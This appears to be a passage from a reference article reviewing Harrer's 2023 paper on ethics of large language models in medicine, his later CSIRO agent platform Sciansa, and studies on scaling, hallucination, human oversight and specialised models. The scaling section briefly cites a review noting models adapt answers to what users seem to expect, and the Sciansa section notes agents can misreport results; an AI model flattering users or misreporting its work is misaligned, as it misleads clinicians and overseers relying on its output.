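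Harrer sorts the remedies into two groups. The nine in the first draw on existing rules, good engineering practice and his own suggestions, so they needed little new science, though several would need new regulation. In the example, the hospital would send no letter until a doctor had approved it. The supplier would declare from the start that the tool summarises notes and does not diagnose. It would also disclose its training data, label every draft as AI-written and treat fairly the clinicians who review its data. The hospital would measure the tool's performance, record errors such as the one about the blood thinner, and share them so the supplier could retrain the tool.

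The seven remedies in the second group still needed research or court rulings. A truthfulness score might mark the line about the blood thinner as doubtful. "Untraining" might remove outdated advice on doses from the model. A tool with a model of the world might flag that a patient who has just bled should not go straight back on the drug. The other remedies were automatic detection of AI-written text, ways to program values into a system, smaller models, and a legal decision on who is liable when someone acts on what the tool wrote.

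Harrer wants ethics committees that can make binding decisions at every stage, from design to auditing. The hospital's committee could stop the launch, while an advisory panel could only object. He also wants secure test environments and training for everyone involved, including patients and regulators. The hospital could use a test environment to run the tool on old records and compare its drafts with the letters doctors sent.

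The table is a useful checklist, and a hospital could turn most of the first group into contract terms. But it doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable or how thoroughly a doctor has to check a draft. A tired doctor could approve 20 letters without opening the notes, and the hospital could still claim to have human oversight. The error about the blood thinner would be easy to miss, because the sentence reads well and the drug was on the admission form. Performance figures would help a little, but if doctors almost never changed a draft, that could mean either that the tool is very good or that they aren't reading the drafts.

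### Alignment and the two-stage timetable

The paper's last ethical heading is the alignment problem, which Harrer defines as the ethical and existential risks that arise when machines violate or fail to follow the values and purpose of the people who create and use them. To solve it, developers need a set of human values and a clear purpose for the system, then a way to program the values in and check that the system keeps to them. Harrer wants developers to declare the values and purpose before release, and in medicine he would put the "do no harm" rule at the centre. He credits OpenAI with a first step in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions more closely.

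He mentions existential risk only in the definition. The rest of the passage is about ordinary product design, where "do no harm" gives less guidance than he implies. A short discharge letter is easier for a family doctor to use, while a long one leaves less out, and the rule doesn't determine which the tool should write. The table is also inconsistent about values. Its first group includes the instruction to build systems that adhere to their users' values, but its second group lists methods for programming values into a system as a subject for research.

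Harrer expects progress in two stages. In the first, over the immediate and medium term, developers apply the ethical measures to existing models and those under development. Regulators pay closer attention, and the first commercial products do narrow jobs such as summarising or writing reports. The discharge tool would belong to this stage. In the second, long-term stage, world models and smaller designs might produce systems that understand the data they handle. He thinks LLMs could become trustworthy companions to doctors and patients only at that point, with uses in diagnosis and personal health coaching. The paper gives no dates for either stage. The prediction that the first niche products would arrive within two years comes from the press release.

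### Publicity and reception

The paper is a Personal View, a type of opinion article, and Harrer is its only author. He ran no experiment and collected no data. Many of his references are news stories and blog posts, which is understandable for a subject only a few months old, but much of the evidence is therefore second-hand. The article is best read as the judgement of an engineer who knew both AI research and hospitals.

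Digital Health CRC overstated the paper in its press release, calling it a peer-reviewed study that "scrutinised" ChatGPT, Med-PaLM and other systems, although Harrer had only discussed what others reported about them. It also claimed that he was the first to propose a comprehensive ethical framework for generative AI in health care. In the paper, Harrer more modestly offers the table as a starting point for discussion that builds on the WHO's work.

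The press release reduced the table to ten principles: the nine remedies in the first group and the legal item from the second. It left out the six technical research proposals, so most readers of the news coverage saw a plan for regulation and little of the research agenda. Startup Daily's *An artificial intelligence ethics expert says Generative AI needs more rules* printed the ten principles, called Harrer an "artificial intelligence ethicist" and misidentified the study's journal as The Lancet. It also quoted his description of generative AI as a "very fancy autocorrect". The "ethicist" label obscures the paper's main strength, its design and testing requirements. These make up most of its remedies, as one might expect from an engineer, and the paper offers little guidance on what to do when two ethical principles conflict.

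Some of the endorsements in the press release came from people with ties to Harrer. Schmiede was his chief executive, and John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, had co-founded the Coalition for Health AI, of which Harrer was a member. Halamka later recommended the framework again in *Finding an Ethical Approach to Large Language Modeling*, written with Cerrato, which repeats Harrer's argument that LLMs create an "illusion of intelligence" without challenging it. Trengove and colleagues replied formally in a letter, *Response to "Attention is not all you need"*, published in eBioMedicine later in 2023.

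## AI agents at CSIRO and the disputed claims of the 2023 paper

Within about a year of publishing the paper, Harrer was leading Science Digital, the CSIRO programme that builds Sciansa. He presented the platform to colleagues in October 2025 as an "agentic AI-powered lab assistant", according to CSIRO's notice *Introducing Sciansa* (2025).

### What Sciansa does

Sciansa's main use so far is in genomics. A sequencing machine reads DNA in fragments, assembly software joins the fragments into a genome, and annotation marks where the genes are and what they probably do. Biologists often need a supercomputer and some programming skill for this. *Sciansa MVP*, a portfolio page by the platform's lead designer, describes an interface where biologists can type a request in ordinary language instead. AI agents then run the scientific software, and the user can combine several steps, such as assembling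 an insect's genome and then predicting the structure of one of its proteins. Other services retrieve passages from documents and evaluate results.

Running software in this way avoids one of the faults Harrer had described. An LLM that answers from memory may invent a gene, but an agent that runs an assembly program gets a result computed from the biologist's own data. The agent can still pick the wrong program or misreport the result.

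CSIRO lists the platform's components but gives little detail on how one agent hands work to another. *A Conceptual Framework for Human-AI Collaborative Genome Annotation* (2025) reviews Virtual Lab, a published multi-agent system in which an agent acting as principal investigator leads others acting as an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. Together they designed small antibody-like proteins that bind to variants of the COVID-19 virus.

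Sciansa also connects to laboratory robots. One workflow photographs insects and their labels for the national collection, with less handling by staff, and prepares the output for a curator to review. People operate some robots remotely, and each session gives the software a demonstration to learn from. CSIRO expects this to lead to automation eventually.

The platform records inputs, models, actions and outputs so a scientist can trace how a result came about. This helps people investigate an error, but someone still has to notice it. CSIRO lists automated verification, guardrails and access permissions under "current and planned work" without saying which parts are finished.

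In early tests, users who were not genomics specialists assembled genomes unaided, interpreted the reports and made justified decisions about experiments. CSIRO does not say how many users there were or how often they made errors. The result matters because Harrer's 2023 rule relied on an expert to catch the machine's mistakes, and Sciansa is most useful to people who lack that expertise.

### How many researchers use it

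Harrer's biography on CSIRO's website describes Sciansa as a platform that "helps over 4,000 researchers". The next sentences announce a first version and an early adopter programme, which would be odd for a tool that thousands of people already relied on. CSIRO employs roughly 6,000 people, so 4,000 would be most of its scientists.

The designer's page gives a lower figure of more than 2,500 scientists "served", with over 11,500 workflows run. That averages fewer than five workflows per person, though some people probably ran many while others tried the platform once. Daily use grew 3.8-fold over six months, but the page doesn't give the starting number. CSIRO's account of the programme has no user count and lists expanding adoption as a goal for the next phase. The 4,000 are most likely the researchers Sciansa was intended for or available to, and even the 2,500 may just be people with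 accounts.

### Google, the TEDx talk and the papers on agents

On 1 August 2024 CSIRO and Google Australia announced they would work together on AI for science, as part of a five-year partnership that began in 2021. Earlier joint projects had used AI to find crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and to map seagrass. *Google Australia and CSIRO Deepen Collaboration to Boost AI in Australian Science* (Riddle, Efstathiou and colleagues, 2024) lists three aims: better tools for researchers, public interest in AI, and a community of scientists who use it. Government News' *CSIRO in AI deal with Google* adds that the agreement covered AI agents and training for scientists in different fields. Google has since funded small genomics projects on Sciansa.

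Harrer's emphasis in the announcement differed from a year earlier, when he had recommended smaller, specialised models as an alternative to ever larger general ones. He praised "narrow" AI such as AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, but told CSIRO (2024) that responsible use of "broad, generative AI" could transform discovery as well as speed it up.

He went further in a TEDxSydney talk, *AI agents: The scientist's new superpower*. The talk was online by 1 February 2025, when the Lifeboat Foundation blog post *AI agents* (2025) shared it and reprinted its description. The description calls agents "not just tools but transformative partners" for scientists and repeats the unsupported claim about a seizure-predicting wearable.

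Two of Harrer's publications are more technical. He wrote one, a commentary on agents in biology, with Rahul Rane and Robert Speight of CSIRO, again for eBioMedicine. According to CSIRO's *AI agents and biological research transformation*, they discuss agents that can design and carry out experiments autonomously, and argue that detailed annotation of what genes do is the foundation for later discoveries. The other is the agent design by Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu, Xiwei Xu, Zhenchang Xing, Harrer and Jon Whittle, which includes guardrails and a log of the agent's actions, much like the records Sciansa keeps. Lu and Zhu specialise in engineering responsible AI, while Rane and Speight work in biology.

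Sciansa mostly applies the 2023 paper's rule that AI should assist people. CSIRO (2025) describes the wider research programme as combining human intelligence with AI, and the platform's designers wanted scientists to see and steer what the agents did. A wrong gene prediction does less immediate harm than a wrong dose, because a biologist can test it in an experiment before anyone acts on it.

Harrer did change his mind about timing. In 2023 he expected LLMs to become trustworthy companions only after new designs had given them some understanding of the world. By early 2025 he was promoting agents built on LLMs as partners, and in his commentary he looked ahead to experiments that agents would run themselves. Better models and access to scientific software may justify the change. But once an agent both chooses and runs the next experiment, a person who reads the final report supervises much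 less of the work.

### Can scaling cure the faults?

Harrer argued against scaling because he thought larger models of the same design would amplify their problems. The best evidence on his side is that the problems persist. A 2026 review in Nature by Jan Clusmann and colleagues, summarised in EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine*, lists risks inherent in the models, including plausible but false statements and a tendency to adapt answers to what the user seems to expect.

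But the amplification he predicted has not happened. Google's Gemma 3 models allow a fairly clean comparison because they share a general design and differ mainly in size and amount of training text, the two things that scaling increases. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 50.7% correctly and the 27-billion-parameter model answered 74.9%. An exam is a poor substitute for testing on a hospital ward, but if scale amplified errors, the larger model should have done worse.

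Later training methods have also helped. *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on 5,000 realistic health conversations, using 48,562 marking criteria written by 262 doctors. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, 60%. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model 25 times cheaper to run than GPT-4o, outscored it, so the improvement did not come from size alone. OpenAI made both the test and the models, which is a reason for some caution about the exact scores.

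Tools can make an even larger difference. In *GeneGPT*, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-3-generation model access to US National Center for Biotechnology Information databases. The model scored 0.83 out of 1 on a set of genomics questions, compared with 0.16 for GPT-3 and 0.12 for ChatGPT without the databases. The models are old, but the comparison is useful because the gain came from looking things up and had little to do with model size.

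Harrer was therefore wrong that scaling would make the faults worse. It is still unclear whether scaling alone could remove them, though the question matters somewhat less in practice now that developers combine scale with other methods. To answer it, researchers would have to train models of several sizes in the same way, give them no tools, and count their serious errors on real patient records. If the error rate stopped falling with size while still well above that of careful doctors, Harrer's narrower claim that scaling alone cannot remove the faults would be correct.

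### Can a model judge its own answers?

According to the 2023 paper, a model cannot assess whether its answer is true and so cannot flag a false one. Griot and colleagues (2025) support this in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. They gave 12 models medical exam questions, altered so that some had no correct option or could not be answered. The models usually answered confidently anyway.

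Other work shows that models' answers contain usable information about their reliability. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers scattered across many meanings, the model was probably making them up. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the method ranked the correct one as more reliable about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Harrer counted this inconsistency as a fault, but the method uses it as a warning sign. It cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time.

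Training affects how often a model admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers end up with models that guess. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its smaller models on a set of hard factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
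| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered about as many questions correctly as the older one but made roughly a third as many errors, because it declined more than half the questions. It could clearly identify, to some extent, which questions it would get wrong. But more than half of the answers it did give were wrong (26 of every 48).

Harrer's claim is false as an absolute statement, but his practical conclusion still holds. A hospital needs to know how many dangerous errors a model leaves unmarked, and showing that the model can spot some of them doesn't establish that number. A suitable test would have a model mark the doubtful lines in thousands of discharge letters while specialists checked every line against the records. If the unmarked lines were as accurate as letters written and checked by doctors, doctors could reasonably review only the marked lines.

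### Does human checking make medical use safe?

Checking helps only if doctors correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 letters wrong and doctors fix 60% of those, leaving 20. If they also introduce errors into 3% of the 950 correct letters, about 29 more will be wrong, for a total of 49. These numbers are invented, but trials have found both doctors who fail to use a model's good advice and doctors who follow its bad advice.

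In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

A second trial by much of the same team found better results for doctors working with GPT-4. In it, 92 doctors worked through cases about how to manage patients, where there is often no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, though they took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so again there was no sign that human judgement had added much to the model's answer.

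These trials can't show what happens when the advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to assess its output critically. Half received correct advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The doctors' training did not prevent this gap, even though they were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small, and the researchers planted far more errors than a good current model would make. Rarer errors might do less damage, but they may be harder to notice, because a doctor who has seen hundreds of good drafts has little reason to look closely at the next one.

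The best case for keeping a person in charge comes from a study of clinics in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. The clinicians made their own decisions, and an OpenAI model in the background warned them of possible errors. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly. OpenAI helped to run the study, so independent repetition would be valuable. The software checked decisions the clinicians had already made, so they had something to compare its advice with, unlike a doctor approving a finished draft.

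Harrer also wanted people to check what goes into a model, and the evidence for this is stronger. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those using their usual sources. Participants using the models often left out important details or missed the right suggestion among several.

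Most of these trials used models that are now well out of date. Stronger models would probably do better alone, which would make it harder for a human reviewer to add anything. *HealthBench* reports early evidence of this, as doctors could improve on answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models but not on answers from its April 2025 models.

So the claim that human checking makes medical use of LLMs safe is wrong if it means that a doctor's approval is enough. That doesn't mean hospitals should remove the doctor, because high scores on written cases don't show that a model can be trusted to examine a frightened patient, notice what the notes leave out or take responsibility for the result. The Nature review that EKFZ for Digital Health summarises calls human oversight essential, but warns that persuasive answers lead clinicians to rely on models too much. It also reports that staff already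 use LLMs without their hospital's knowledge, which means the hospital can't organise checks on them.

A large trial with real patients could settle most of the dispute. It would compare clinicians alone, clinicians who review a model's draft, clinicians whose decisions a model reviews and, for low-risk problems, a model alone with a way to reach a doctor in an emergency. The main measure should be harm to patients, because diagnostic scores would miss the errors that matter most.

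### Do small specialised models suit medicine better?

Harrer combined two ideas here, small size and medical training, and the evidence on each is different.

Medical training can greatly improve a small model. Google made MedGemma by training Gemma 3 further on medical material. This raised the 27-billion-parameter model's MedQA score from 74.9% to 87.7%, within three points of DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Google estimated that MedGemma cost about a tenth as much to run as R1. A hospital could also keep such a model on its own computers, which would address the Nature review's concern about patient data going to outside systems.

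However, specialisation has often added little. Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared medical LLMs with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each. The medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and tied in the rest. They concluded that earlier studies had made medical models look better than they were by testing the general ones with unsuitable prompts. In Jin and colleagues' genomics test, two small models trained on biomedical text scored below 0.1, far behind the general model that could search a database.

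MedGemma may have done better because it started from a stronger general model and had better medical training. It is less of an alternative to large general models than Harrer had in mind, since most of its ability comes from one developer's general-purpose research. The claim that small specialised models are better has so far failed for difficult questions that range across medicine. It remains unsettled for narrow jobs such as coding records or drafting one kind of letter, where cost and privacy may matter more than a few points of accuracy. Hospitals could test it by giving both kinds of model the same records, search tools and budget, then comparing serious errors and the time staff spent correcting them.

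### The WHO's later guidance

In January 2024 the WHO published guidance on large multi-modal models, generative AI systems that can handle images and other data as well as text. The guidance, like Harrer's table, is based on the WHO's six principles from 2021. Like Harrer, the WHO is concerned about false output, biased training data, privacy and unclear liability. It also calls for patients and clinicians to be involved from the design stage.

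The WHO is more specific about who should do what, dividing more than 40 recommendations among developers, governments, and the hospitals and companies that deploy the models. It says governments should assign a regulator to approve medical uses. Independent auditors should assess the effects of widely used models after release and publish the results, broken down by groups such as age, race and disability. Harrer also wanted audits and binding ethics committees, but a hospital could do much of what his table lists with its own staff and supplier.

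The guidance also treats over-reliance as a separate risk, warning that clinicians may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or hand difficult moral choices to a model. The later trials exposed this weakness in human oversight. Like Harrer's framework, though, the guidance sets no limit on the errors a reviewer may miss.
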